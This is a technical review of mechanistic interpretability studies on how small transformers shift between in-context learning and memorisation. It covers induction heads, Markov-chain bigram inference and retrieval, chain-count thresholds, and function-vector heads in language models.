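With 100 dimensions, the vector has room for the frequency of every possible pair. In A B A B A C A, two of the six transitions are A to B and one is A to C. A decoder given the current state A can divide 2/6 by 3/6 to get a probability of 2/3 for B, the same estimate an induction circuit with strict matching gives. The induction circuit uses the current state to select positions before averaging, while this circuit averages over all positions and selects afterwards, so its vector has to hold the whole transition table.

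With few chains, the network memorised even when its vector had about 100 dimensions, which was enough for it to generalise. The data therefore determined how training used those dimensions.

The researchers found the same in a full transformer whose second attention layer they forced to attend evenly. All four phases appeared, including bigram inference, once the residual stream was about 100 dimensions wide, compared with 64 in their standard network.

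These experiments show that the change from inference to retrieval doesn't always require a different attention pattern, and that even attention in the second layer is not a sure sign of retrieval. A wide enough network could keep encoding, averaging and decoding throughout, and change only what the encoder records and what the decoder has stored. But the researchers had removed the alternative in both cases, so the results don't show whether a wide transformer that could form an induction circuit would use this one instead. Gibson and colleagues note that the task recognition head can generalise only under much stricter conditions than an induction head.

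### What the two bigram algorithms share

In the standard network, the two bigram algorithms share the first layer's attention to the previous state. Both depend on which transitions occurred, so this step does not need to change when the network switches algorithms. The second layer's attention has to change, because bigram inference uses only the transitions out of the current state, whereas bigram retrieval uses all transitions to identify the chain.

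The layers have different roles in the labelling task than in the Markov-chain task. In Singh and colleagues' two-layer network, the second layer kept matching and copying, while the first layer switched from attending to the previous image to attending to the label itself.

| | Labelling task | Markov chains |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier strategy | ICL | Bigram inference |
| Later strategy | Context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) | Bigram retrieval |
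| First-layer attention | Changes from the previous image to the label itself | Stays mainly on the previous state |
| Second-layer attention | Keeps matching the query and copying | Changes from matching to averaging |
| Main evidence | Weights exchanged between checkpoints | Attention patterns, traced connections and patched activations |

Each network keeps the part that both of its strategies use. CIWL doesn't use the image beside a label, but it still has to find one label and copy it. Bigram retrieval doesn't have to find a particular position, but it still uses the pairs. The strategies are likely to compete in the layer that changes, which is the first layer in the labelling task and the second in the Markov task. In the Markov task, a head in that layer can't both concentrate on a few matches and spread its attention evenly.

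An experiment by Park and colleagues suggests that the shared step is important. They gave the network tokens that specified the latest transition as well as the current state, so the first layer no longer had to fetch the previous state. The unigram retrieval phase then disappeared. They suspect that bigram retrieval normally takes longer to learn than unigram retrieval partly because the network must form a complex attention head. If so, a network that has learned bigram inference already has a part of bigram retrieval that is slow to learn. Neither group tested whether this makes bigram retrieval form sooner.

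The circuits for bigram inference and bigram retrieval share first-layer attention, but their first MLPs encode pairs for different purposes. For inference, the encoding must let the second layer match the previous state and read out the current one. For retrieval, it has to help distinguish the training chains, and two transitions that are equally likely in every chain could have the same code. For retrieval, the second MLP also has to learn the stored transition probabilities.

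### The missing exchange of weights

Singh and colleagues combined halves of the network from different checkpoints to show that the second layer was reusable. Neither Park and colleagues nor Gibson and colleagues report such a test on the Markov task, though Gibson and colleagues did cut connections, replace activations, restrict attention and change how quickly particular parts learned. The evidence that the first layer is reused in the Markov task is therefore weaker than the evidence for the second layer in the labelling task.

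The corresponding test would use a network that moves from bigram inference to bigram retrieval. It would combine the network's embeddings and first layer from the inference phase with its second layer from the end of training. If the combined network still retrieved the training chains, the first layer from the inference phase would work for both algorithms, and the handover would happen in the second layer.

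Also splitting the network between the first layer's attention and its MLP would help show whether training reuses both or only the attention. The network might keep attending to the previous state but learn a new encoding of pairs. In that case, the early attention layer would work with the final version of everything after it, but the early attention layer and MLP together would not. A failure would be harder to interpret than a success, because the early and final parts might use different directions of the residual stream even if each still did the same job.

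## What decides which Markov-chain circuit wins, and when it is replaced

Gibson and colleagues trained the same two-layer network on different numbers of chains, K, and found that K largely determines which circuit takes over. They describe two thresholds, K1 and K2.

| Training chains | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Fewer than K1, about 94 | Unigram inference, then unigram retrieval, then bigram retrieval. No induction head forms. |
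| Between K1 and K2 | Unigram inference, then bigram inference through an induction head, then bigram retrieval. |
| More than K2, an estimated 5,000 to 7,000 | Unigram inference, then bigram inference, which lasts. |

The threshold K1 was measured, but the threshold K2 was only extrapolated. K1 seems to depend on which circuit forms faster, while K2 probably depends on how many chains the network can store.

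### A race that the induction head can lose

To find K1, Gibson and colleagues trained networks for 10,000 steps and measured the share of second-layer attention that went to states that had followed the current state earlier in the sequence. They counted an induction head as formed if this share ever passed 0.45, and looked for the value of K at which networks began to form one. The lowest loss networks reached on unseen chains dropped sharply at the same K, so the attention measure agrees with the networks' behaviour.

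A threshold could arise simply because a different algorithm becomes better as K grows. Near K1, the alternative to the induction head is unigram retrieval, which identifies the chain from how often each state occurs. With more chains, more of them have similar state frequencies, so even a perfect version of unigram retrieval gets worse. The induction head's bigram inference doesn't use the training chains, so its loss doesn't depend on K, and at some K the two training losses cross.

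Gibson and colleagues argue that learning speed decides the outcome instead. Memorising takes longer as the number of chains, K, grows, while the induction head forms after about the same number of steps at any K. Park and colleagues had also observed this stable timing across a 32-fold range of K. When K is small, memorising has already removed much of the loss by the time the induction head could form.

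A mixture of two predictors shows why an early lead grows. Let a be the probability that unigram retrieval gives to the state that actually comes next, and b the probability that bigram inference gives it. A gate g, between 0 and 1, mixes them:

p = g·a + (1 − g)·b

The loss is −ln p, so gradient descent changes the gate at a rate proportional to

(a − b)/p

and g rises whenever retrieval predicts better. For a weight u in the retrieval circuit and a weight v in the inference circuit, the rates are proportional to

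(g/p) · ∂a/∂u and ((1 − g)/p) · ∂b/∂v

Suppose retrieval gives the next state a probability of 0.4, and the partly formed induction circuit gives it 0.2. With g = 0.5, p is 0.3 and the factor (1 − g)/p is about 1.7. The gate moves towards retrieval, and by g = 0.9 the factor has fallen to about 0.26. If the gate adjusts faster than the circuits, a small early lead decides which circuit wins, even when the other would have predicted better once complete.

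The gate is a simplification. Nobody has located one in the network, and a transformer's components add logits instead of averaging probabilities. But Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, had reached a similar result without a gate. They trained a network with one attention layer and an MLP on K fixed item-label pairs, with two possible labels. Each context held 100 labelled items, including the query item. In their simplified model, the MLP memorises labels, the attention head copies the label from the context, and the model adds their scores.

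The attention head then learns at a speed proportional to c/N, where N is the number of items in the context and c is the average probability that the MLP still gives to the wrong label. At the start, c is about 0.5. If the MLP memorises enough to bring c down to 0.05 before the head has formed, the head learns at a tenth of its original speed, and perfect memorisation would stop it learning altogether. The same loss of training signal appears in Musat and colleagues' equations. At first, the head does not slow the MLP in return, because it has not yet formed.

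Nguyen and Reddy's network switched from memorising to copying at about 10,000 pairs. They contrasted their explanation with the idea that a network learns from context because it has run out of room to memorise, and concluded that the architecture determines which of the two explanations applies.

### Testing the race

If a race sets K1, small differences between networks should decide which circuit wins when K is near K1. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with different random seeds at K = 94. Most either formed an induction head early or had not formed one after 50,000 steps. Nguyen and Reddy saw the same split near their own threshold. In their theory, the time an induction head takes to form depends exponentially on its initial weights, so small differences in those weights can change that time greatly.

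In one experiment, Gibson and colleagues directly slowed the learning of the induction head by cutting the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous state to a tenth of its size, and they lengthened training to compensate. K1 roughly doubled. This is strong evidence against the simpler explanation that the algorithm with the lower loss wins, because the change affects only the gradient and both algorithms could still reach the same losses as before.

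In the other experiment, the second MLP received a learned vector that identified the chain behind each sequence, so the network no longer had to work out the chain from the context. K1 rose about tenfold. This result is harder to interpret, because the extra information makes memorising more accurate as well as faster. Control runs confirmed that each change mostly affected its target. Supplying the chain's identity sped up unigram retrieval at small K but did not change when the induction head formed at large K. Slowing the attention delayed the induction head but not unigram retrieval.

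Both experiments moved K1 upwards. The opposite test would hold back memorising and check whether an induction head forms with fewer than 94 chains. Park and colleagues suggested that bigram inference might be able to form at low K but that retrieval forms first. One of their results supports this. When they shrank the MLPs' hidden layers from four times the width of the residual stream to a quarter of it, bigram inference appeared with only 32 chains. When they enlarged the hidden layers to 16 times the width, it never appeared with 64 chains. But smaller MLPs also have less capacity to store chains, so this change doesn't isolate the effect of memorising speed.

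### Why the induction head forms suddenly

Near K1, the outcome is all or nothing partly because the induction head forms abruptly. The network predicts from state frequencies for a long time, then its loss drops within a short stretch of training.

To explain the drop, Gibson and colleagues built a reduced attention-only transformer. The ten states are statistically interchangeable, so a whole table of attention scores between states can shrink to a single number. They trained this model on new random chains for every sequence, which corresponds to an unlimited K. It reproduced the plateau and the drop, and only two of its attention parameters grew much:

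- δ, the strength of the first layer's preference for the previous state
- β, the strength with which the second layer matches the current state against what the first layer has written

An induction head needs both. On the plateau both are close to zero, and the loss is approximately

loss ≈ (loss of unigram inference) − c_β · β(1 + δ) − c_δ · δ

If only the product βδ mattered, the starting point would be a saddle with zero gradient, from which β and δ could both become positive or both become negative. An induction head forms only if both become positive. The terms in β alone and δ alone are small, but they push both parameters in the positive direction.

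The push on δ comes from a weak regularity in random chains. Because some states tend to repeat, the next state is slightly more likely than chance to match the state before the current one. For ten states, the probability of a match averages about 10.8% instead of 10%. Extra attention to the previous state therefore improves the prediction a little, although this is unrelated to how an induction head works.

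The push on β arises because the first layer initially averages over all the states so far. Suppose B often follows A. At a position that holds B, the average contains slightly too much A, since the previous state was probably A. When the current state is A, attending more to positions whose averages are rich in A therefore favours predicting B. The surplus at position i is one state among i, or about 1/i, and these surpluses sum to about ln N over a sequence of length N. The second layer spreads its attention over N positions, so the push is proportional to (ln N)/N.

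Both parameters grow slowly and steadily while the loss barely moves. Once they are of order one, the exponentials in the attention formula concentrate each layer's attention, and each layer makes the other more useful. The loss then falls steeply. β grows faster than δ and largely sets the waiting time, which gives

formation time ∝ N/ln N

when the network is trained only on its final prediction. Going from 256 to 1,024 states should make the wait about 3.2 times as long. If the network has to predict every state in the sequence, the early positions supply a stronger signal. The time is then proportional to N/(ln N)², and the same change in length makes it about 2.6 times as long.

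This is much milder than the N² growth that Muşat and colleagues derived for the item-label task, probably in part because only one pair in their context helped with the query, however long the context was. In a Markov chain, the current state has occurred about N/10 times before, so the useful evidence grows with sequence length.

Gibson and colleagues tested the account by resampling the second-to-last state of each sequence, which removes the tendency to return. The theory then predicts that δ can grow only through its coupling to β. Since β grows in proportion to training time, δ should grow with the square of time instead of linearly. In the reduced model, δ did grow quadratically.

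A similar accident starts the learning in Nguyen and Reddy's task. They drew the labels in each context at random, so the correct label was slightly more likely to be the more common one in the context. This weak correlation pushes the attention head towards copying labels. If every context contained equal numbers of the two labels, the push would vanish, and their equations would no longer guarantee that the head learns to copy.

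The scaling law applies to fewer settings than the explanation of the sudden drop. It held in the reduced model and in fuller networks with a learned bias for each relative position, trained by plain stochastic gradient descent. It failed with rotary position embeddings. With AdamW, which rescales each weight's updates by the size of its recent gradients, the formation time hardly depended on length when the network predicted every state. The network used to measure K1 has rotary embeddings and is trained with AdamW, so N/ln N doesn't predict when its induction head will form.

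### How long bigram inference lasts

Above K1, the induction head forms before the network has memorised much, and bigram inference takes over. But bigram retrieval has a lower training loss, so training keeps pushing the network towards it. Gibson and colleagues measured the delay from the formation of the induction head until the training loss fell below that of ideal bigram inference, which is impossible without memorising. The delay grew with K, and they fitted it with

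delay ∝ (K2 − K)⁻²

plus a linear term. The fit gives K2 ≈ 7,000, where the delay becomes infinite.

This estimate depends heavily on the assumed formula, because the steep rise that defines K2 lies far beyond the range of K in the main set of networks. That set covered K from 8 to 1,024, with a million training steps for each network. Between K = 128 and K = 1,024, K2 − K falls only from about 6,900 to about 6,000, so the power law by itself lengthens the delay by about a third.

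The other estimate comes from individual chains. A chain counted as memorised if the network beat ideal bigram inference on its sequences by more than the chance fluctuations in networks trained on unlimited chains. The share of memorised chains rose along an S-shaped curve during training, and Gibson and colleagues extrapolated each curve to its final level. By this extrapolation, a network trained on more than about 256 chains would memorise only some of them even with unlimited training. The final share fell roughly linearly with the number of chains, K, and the line would reach zero at about 5,000 chains.

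The two figures agree in order of magnitude, but both rely on extrapolation from networks of the same kind, so each only weakly confirms the other. K2, which Gibson and colleagues present as a hypothesis, is hard to observe directly because a network that still uses bigram inference when training stops might have switched with more training.

The loss and complexity formula from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* implies instead that the switch to memorising comes later as K grows, but always comes as long as memorising has the lower loss. According to Gibson and colleagues, ideal bigram retrieval has a lower loss than bigram inference over a wide range of K. Bigram inference can therefore last forever only if something prevents a real network from reaching that ideal. Both accounts predict longer delays at larger K, and only long training runs with thousands of chains could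 distinguish them.

### What limits the number of stored chains

The number of chains the network can memorise is plausibly limited, since 7,000 chains have 630,000 free probabilities and the network has only about 100,000 weights. These counts don't give a precise limit, because the network doesn't need to store every probability exactly to do better than bigram inference. Memorising starts to become partial at 256 chains, which have about 23,000 free probabilities.

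To find which part of the circuit limits its capacity, Gibson and colleagues returned to their minimal, attention-free version of the task recognition head, with one MLP as encoder and another as decoder. They searched for the largest K at which its training loss was still lower than that of ideal bigram inference, then repeated the search with different designs.

| Change to the minimal model | Effect on the largest K |
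|---|---|
| Deeper encoder (two hidden layers instead of one) | Almost none |
| Wider task vector, up to about 100 dimensions | Grows roughly exponentially |
| Deeper decoder (two hidden layers instead of one) | Rises from about 100 to between 1,000 and 10,000 |

Turning a task vector into the right row of the right matrix seems harder than encoding the pairs. It depends on how much information the vector can carry and how complicated a function the decoder can compute. In a transformer, the width of the residual stream limits how much information the vector can carry, and the second MLP is the decoder.

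The minimal model is better evidence for this explanation than for the figure of 7,000. The transformer's second MLP has one hidden layer, and the minimal model with a decoder of that depth stops beating bigram inference at about 100 chains. The version that reaches thousands of chains has a deeper decoder than the transformer does. The transformer may do extra decoding through connections that the traced circuit leaves out, since cutting them badly damaged networks trained on 64 and 128 chains. Training runs in the searches lasted 400,000 steps, so some apparent limits could reflect slow learning instead of a lack of capacity.

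### Wider networks and simpler chains

Park and colleagues varied the network and the task while holding computation roughly constant. They estimated computation as six times the number of training tokens times the number of weights. A network four times as wide has about 16 times as many weights, so it trains for about 6,700 steps instead of 108,000.

With a residual stream of 256 dimensions instead of 64, bigram inference appeared only at 1,024 or more chains, up from 64. The wider network's shorter training is unlikely to be the cause, since the standard network formed its induction head after only about 600 steps. Park and colleagues concluded that a wider network memorises faster, so retrieval wins at values of K where inference won before. The race account predicts this direction of change, but it can't explain the factor of 16 because it gives no formula for how memorising speeds up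 with width.

The result depends on holding computation constant. When Park and colleagues instead trained every network for 10,000 steps, larger networks did better on unseen chains, and bigram inference seemed to need a minimum network size. With equal computation, this minimum disappeared and smaller networks formed bigram inference more readily. They think unequal computation also explains an earlier report that in-context learning (ICL) emerges only in large enough models.

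A 256-dimensional network is also wide enough to do bigram inference through a task vector, so its predictions alone don't show whether it has an induction head.

Reducing the number of states from ten to two almost eliminated bigram inference, even with 2,048 chains. A two-state chain has only two free probabilities, so 2,048 of them have 4,096 in total, about as many as 45 ten-state chains. In both groups' standard networks, bigram inference appeared only at values of K above 45. We should expect this result if K1 depends on how much there is to memorise rather than on the number of chains itself.

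The two algorithms are also harder to tell apart when the chains have two states, because nearly every new chain is close to a stored one and the network loses little by memorising.

### Tokens, positions and heads

Unigram retrieval disappeared when Park and colleagues used tokens that also specified the latest transition. They explain that with 110 tokens instead of ten, counting transitions was as easy as counting states, so bigram retrieval was simpler and also performed better on the training data. Strategies still compete in this setting, but unigram retrieval is no longer one of them. K1 is the point where bigram inference begins to beat unigram retrieval, so a value measured with ordinary tokens doesn't apply to a network that never uses unigram retrieval.

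Learned position vectors had the opposite effect. When Park and colleagues used them instead of rotary embeddings, unigram retrieval lasted longer and the number of chains at which they observed bigram inference rose from 64 to 256. They suspect that learned vectors make the attention to previous states harder to form. If so, this closely parallels an earlier result, in which K1 doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed that attention.

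A circuit that falls behind early can still develop later. The network with 128 chains and learned position vectors developed bigram inference after a long unigram retrieval phase. This is consistent with the gating argument, because the leading circuit shrinks the other's gradient without removing it. Unigram retrieval is also imperfect with this many chains, so an induction head can still reduce the loss. K1 may therefore depend partly on how long training runs. Gibson and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps when they measured K1, and for 50,000 when they compared seeds.

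Networks with one attention head and with 16 passed through nearly the same phases as the standard network. Park and colleagues had expected 16 heads to let several algorithms coexist and a single head to make the changes between them sharper. They suggest that one head can serve several algorithms by using different parts of the residual stream. The competition in this task therefore doesn't seem to come from a shortage of heads.

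Position vectors have the opposite effect in the labelling task, where Singh and colleagues found that ICL emerged only with learned position vectors. The two tasks differ in sequence length, number of items and whether the network has MLPs, and no experiment has isolated which difference matters.

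## Evidence from other tasks and from language models

In the labelling task and the Markov-chain task, researchers changed parts of the networks and observed which strategy resulted. Most studies of other tasks and of language models measured only the networks' answers or attention patterns. Such measurements can show which strategy replaces which, but not whether the two share a circuit.

### When in-weights learning comes first

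In the two-layer labelling network, in-context learning (ICL) formed before the memory-based strategy, but this order depends on the task. In *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) trained four-layer transformers on two tasks, varying how reliable the context was and how quickly the correct answers changed during training.

In the sinusoid task, the context contains ten points from a wave, y = A sin(x + φ), and the network has to predict y for a new x. It can work out the wave from the ten points (ICL) or store the current wave in its weights, which is in-weights learning (IWL). The wave drifts from one training step to the next:

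θ(t) = α θ(t − 1) + (1 − α) θ′(t)

Here θ is the pair A and φ, θ′ is a new random draw, and α sets how stable the wave is. The other task uses Omniglot characters, each labelled 0 or 1. The context contains two labelled characters, one from the query's class. Ku and colleagues could flip the characters' labels during training or make some of the context labels wrong.

To see which strategy a network used, they gave it a context from a new task that conflicted with the current training task. They measured the network's error against the answer that the context implied (E_ICL) and against the answer that training implied (E_IWL), and calculated

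preference for ICL = E_IWL / (E_ICL + E_IWL)

A score near 1 means the network follows the context, and a score near 0 means it follows its weights. The Flip test uses the same idea.

When the characters' labels stayed fixed, the Omniglot network started with ICL and gradually shifted towards IWL, as Singh and colleagues had found. The sinusoid network did the opposite at α = 0.8, starting with IWL and moving to ICL later, most clearly when the context points had little noise. IWL is easy here partly because the drift rule mixes each new draw with the old value, which keeps the wave close to an average one. At α = 0.8, A and φ vary only a third as much as the random draws, so a network that stores one typical wave already predicts fairly well.

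Ku and colleagues then reversed the order in the Omniglot task by reducing the number of characters from 1,623 to 100, so that the network first preferred IWL and later switched to ICL. Memorising is much easier with 100 characters because the number of random sequences needed to see all N characters grows roughly as N ln N, which is about 26 times smaller for 100 characters than for 1,623.

Each label in this experiment flipped about once every 2,000 steps, or about 25 times during training, so the stored labels kept going out of date while the labels in the context stayed 95% correct. This may be why the network eventually moved to ICL. In Singh and colleagues' task the labels never change, so a network that memorises early is not under this pressure to switch.

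One result seems to conflict with transience. When the labels never flipped and the context was always correct, the Omniglot network still relied mainly on ICL at the end of training. Ku and colleagues suggest that 1,623 labels were too hard to memorise. But their runs covered only 6.4 million sequences, whereas the memory-based strategy in the two-layer labelling network needed about 20 million to take over completely. A longer run might have shown the same handover.

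### Measuring the cost of learning a strategy

Ku and colleagues argue that a network first adopts whichever strategy is cheaper to learn, even if the other is better in the long run. They measure this cost by the prequential codelength, which adds up the network's loss on each new example before it trains on that example:

L = −Σ log P(y_t | x_t, θ_(t−1))

where θ_(t−1) now stands for the network's weights after the first t − 1 examples. A strategy that a network learns quickly has a low total because the loss soon falls. For example, a network that guesses between two labels for 5,000 steps and then makes no more errors has a total of about 3,500. One whose loss falls steadily to zero over 20,000 steps has a total of about 6,900, although both end up equally accurate.

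The cost of each strategy was measured in a separate network, trained on data that strongly favoured that strategy. For ICL, the task changed at every step and the context was fully reliable. For IWL, the task never changed and the context was nearly useless. ICL had the lower cost in the Omniglot task and IWL had the lower cost in the sinusoid task. In both tasks, the strategy with the lower cost appeared first.

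Measuring each strategy separately misses any help that one gives the other. In the two-layer labelling network, ICL alone took longer to learn than context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) alone, so we would wrongly predict from this measure that CIWL comes first. The measure probably works better on Ku and colleagues' version of Omniglot, which has only two labels to copy.

These experiments provide only behavioural evidence. They show that the order can reverse and that the difficulty of memorising affects it, but not which parts of the networks carried out either strategy.

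### Could early in-context learning speed up memorising?

Ku and colleagues compare ICL to an animal's ability to adapt during its lifetime, and IWL to genetic evolution. Biologists have proposed that this ability can speed up evolution, because it keeps individuals alive in a new environment until their descendants inherit the useful trait (the Baldwin effect). Ku and colleagues suggest that early ICL might similarly help a transformer memorise solutions to complex tasks, but they do not test the idea.

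The closest existing test gives little support to the idea that ICL helps CIWL form. When Singh and colleagues blocked ICL, CIWL formed on nearly its usual schedule. But that task may have been too simple for such help to matter, because a network can learn each of the task's 12,800 associations directly from the loss, without first solving the sequence by another method. The idea is more plausible for tasks in which a network receives almost no training signal until it can produce partly correct answers. A test would need to block ICL in such a task and measure how long memorising took.

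### Transience with a single attention layer

ICL can also be transient in a network too small to contain an induction circuit. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) trained a transformer with one attention layer followed by an MLP. Each context contained 30 points on a sphere, and each point took the label of the nearest of five hidden class vectors. The researchers used m fixed sets of these vectors for training and tested ICL on new sets.

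| Sets of class vectors in training (m) | Strategy |
|---|---|
| 2 | IWL almost from the start |
| 4, 8 or 16 | ICL appears, then fades |
| 512 or 2,048 | ICL persists for much longer |

With m = 16, accuracy on new sets peaked and then fell, while accuracy on the 16 training sets kept improving. Data diversity had a similar effect in the Markov chain task, where ICL was also transient only at intermediate levels of diversity.

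Each token in this network already contains both a point and its label, so one attention layer can find similar points and copy their labels without a previous-token head. At the peak of ICL, the weights resembled a construction derived in advance, in which each context label gets a vote that grows with the similarity between its point and the query, and the network predicts from the votes. This is equivalent to one step of a learning procedure called kernel gradient descent on the examples in the context.

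By the end of training, the weights no longer matched this construction, and the researchers found them hard to interpret, partly because the MLP also processes the attention layer's output. The handover must differ from the one in the labelling network, because this model has no earlier attention layer that could switch its attention from the previous item to the label. Transience therefore doesn't depend on that mechanism. The researchers inspected the weights but did not intervene on them, so they did not establish whether the memory reuses the attention layer. The replication also isn't fully independent, since all three researchers had worked on the 2025 labelling study.

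### Three circuits that use progressively more of the context

Sometimes the context shows which task the network has to perform without containing the answer. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) studied how a network learns to use such a context. It used three tasks, each of which assigned its own random labels to 64 classes of items. Each context showed four items with their labels from one task, followed by a query item that usually was not among the four. The network had to infer the task from the examples and give the query's label in that task.

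The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by an MLP. Its accuracy rose in three steps, and its attention pattern changed at each one.

| Circuit | Accuracy | First layer | Second layer | Context used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-context | 30–40% | Query attends to itself | Query attends to itself | None |
| Semi-context | About 75% | Query attends to the labels | Query attends to itself | Labels only |
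| Full-context | 100% | Labels attend to their items | Query attends to the labels | Items and labels |

The non-context circuit uses only IWL. It stores the query's three possible labels but doesn't identify which task applies, so it's right about a third of the time.

The semi-context circuit improves on this without using the pairing of items and labels. To see how, suppose there are only two tasks, and that within each task every item has a different label. The query has the label 5 in one task and 9 in the other. If 9 appears in the context beside another item, the query can't have the label 9 in this task, so the answer must be 5. With K items and four examples, the wrong candidate appears in the context with probability 4/(K − 1), and otherwise the network has to guess. Its accuracy is then

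1/2 + 2/(K − 1)

which is 79% for 8 items, 63% for 16 and 56% for 32. Minegishi and colleagues trained networks that could use only the semi-context attention pattern, and their accuracy closely matched these values. The formula also explains why networks with 128 or more classes skipped this stage, as the labels alone then tell them very little.

Like CIWL, the semi-context circuit uses labels from the context and ignores the items beside them. When Minegishi and colleagues shuffled the labels among the examples, accuracy rose as this circuit formed, so the network benefited from the labels even when they were paired with the wrong items. But CIWL chooses its answer from the labels in the context, whereas the semi-context circuit uses them to narrow down answers stored in the weights.

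The full-context circuit also depends on stored answers, because the query's label in the current task is not in the context. This makes it closer to bigram retrieval on Markov chains than to ICL in the strict sense. Its second layer collects the pairs formed by the first layer, much as the task recognition head in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* averages pairs into a task vector. Over training, the network therefore used its context increasingly while continuing to use the answers stored in its weights.

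The attention patterns suggest some reuse between stages. When the non-context circuit gives way to the semi-context circuit, the second layer keeps attending to the query and only the first layer changes. The full-context circuit's first layer does the same job as the previous-token head in an induction circuit. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that learning to copy may therefore help a network learn to recognise tasks, but they did not test this by transplanting layers.

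With two heads per layer, the stages overlapped. One head kept the non-context pattern while the other developed the full-context one, and accuracy rose smoothly. Around step 30,000, the second head briefly showed the semi-context pattern, but this wasn't visible in the accuracy curve. A network with several heads can thus keep two strategies in different heads, at least when the strategies don't require the same things of each head. A smooth accuracy curve also doesn't rule out abrupt changes in individual circuits.

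Minegishi and colleagues looked for the same patterns in GPT2-XL, a 48-layer language model. They gave it 872 prompts, each containing two film reviews labelled by sentiment and a third review to classify. Labels attended to their own reviews most strongly in the early layers, while the query attended to the labels mainly in middle and later layers, which is the order the full-context circuit would need. This is weak evidence for the same circuit, because the researchers averaged attention over all the heads in each layer and did not test the effect of removing heads. GPT2-XL was also already fully trained, so the experiment can't show a handover.

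### Giving the context and the query separate pathways

If ICL and IWL interfere because they share parts of a network, separating those parts should let both persist. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (2026), using the Omniglot task that Chan and colleagues introduced.

Ordinary transformers that were good at in-weights learning (IWL) grouped their vectors at the query position by the query's character, and those that were good at in-context learning (ICL) separated them by the label that the context gave that character. Few networks did both well. The quality of each grouping, measured across three training settings and four checkpoints, rose with performance on the corresponding strategy.

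They then built a network with separate pathways for the context and the query, which combines the two only at the output by taking their inner product. It did well on both the ICL and IWL tests under training conditions in which ordinary transformers favoured one or the other, and did so again on a second artificial task based on arithmetic.

This supports the suggestion from 2023 that the strategies compete for room in the residual stream. Intervening on the architecture gives stronger evidence than a correlation would, but it doesn't identify which parts the strategies share in an ordinary transformer. Separate pathways may also make each strategy easier to learn for reasons unrelated to competition. The balance between the strategies is also sensitive to the width of the image encoder's output. Increasing it from 64 to 512 nearly eliminated ICL, even though a further layer reduced the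 vectors to 64 dimensions before they reached the transformer. Chen and colleagues suspect that richer image vectors made the context less necessary.

### From induction heads to function-vector heads

Language models can do tasks whose answers aren't in the context. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model can answer "Cairo", although an induction head has no "Cairo" to copy. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified attention heads whose outputs carry information about the task itself. The sum of these outputs, called a function vector, can make a model perform the task without useful examples. In GPT-J, an open language model, the heads with the strongest effect attended mostly to the answers in the examples, as induction heads would, but several of them didn't behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

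Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head a function-vector score and an induction score, which measures how strongly the head attends like an induction head on repeated random tokens.

1. Average the head's output over many correct prompts for a task, such as naming capitals.
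2. Give the model a prompt for the same task with the example answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer show the task.
3. Replace the head's output with the average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

They then took the top 2% of heads on each score. In seven of the 12 models, the two groups shared no heads, and in the other five the overlap was only 5 to 15%. Still, function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score.

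This correlation affects ablation results. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each fell more than when they removed random heads. But when they spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters reduced accuracy no more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop. In the smallest model, the two kinds of heads mattered about equally.

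The result seems to contradict Olsson and colleagues' argument that induction heads account for most in-context learning, but much of the disagreement comes from how in-context learning is measured. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In the larger models, removing induction heads reduced this improvement more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as model size increased. Induction heads thus seem to help models continue ordinary text, while function-vector heads matter more for learning a task from examples.

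Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through training in seven models from Pythia, an open model family with public checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had behaved like induction heads earlier, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

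Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations for why some function-vector heads start with high induction scores that later fall. Induction could be a stepping stone that makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn, or these heads could carry out both mechanisms at once, with the induction score falling because their attention is divided. Yin and Steinhardt prefer the first explanation, since removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still greatly harmed performance. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so induction can't be a necessary stage for every head.

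A falling induction score in Pythia could reflect a change in the head itself or, as in the labelling network, in the layers before it. Exchanging weights between checkpoints could help distinguish these cases. Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads only in finished models, so their evidence is causal for the final circuits but correlational for the handover. Both mechanisms in the handover use the context, so it doesn't show ICL giving way to memory.

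### Training a language model without a reward for copying

If induction heads are a stepping stone, a model that hardly develops them should have trouble learning tasks from examples. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by training two language models with a billion parameters on the same text. They trained one normally. For the other, they removed the loss at every token that an induction head could have predicted, which was 31.7% of the tokens. If "New York" occurs twice in a passage, for example, the model isn't trained to predict the second "York". They call the method HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

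| | Normal training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with an induction score above 80% | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Accuracy at continuing repeated random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Accuracy on 34 tasks whose answers a model has to generate | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same tasks, with the correct answer never among the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

A control model that lost the same number of tokens at random positions copied almost as well as the normal one, so the choice of positions caused the drop in copying. The HAPAX model still learned tasks from examples at about the same point in training, and it developed function-vector heads that remained important for its answers.

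Models can therefore learn tasks from examples without strong induction heads, at least at this scale, and these heads may even hurt performance. When the correct answer couldn't appear among the examples, the HAPAX model did better on 26 of the 28 tasks where the two models differed significantly. The normal model seems to have answered some questions by copying, which helped when the answer was in the context and hurt when it wasn't.

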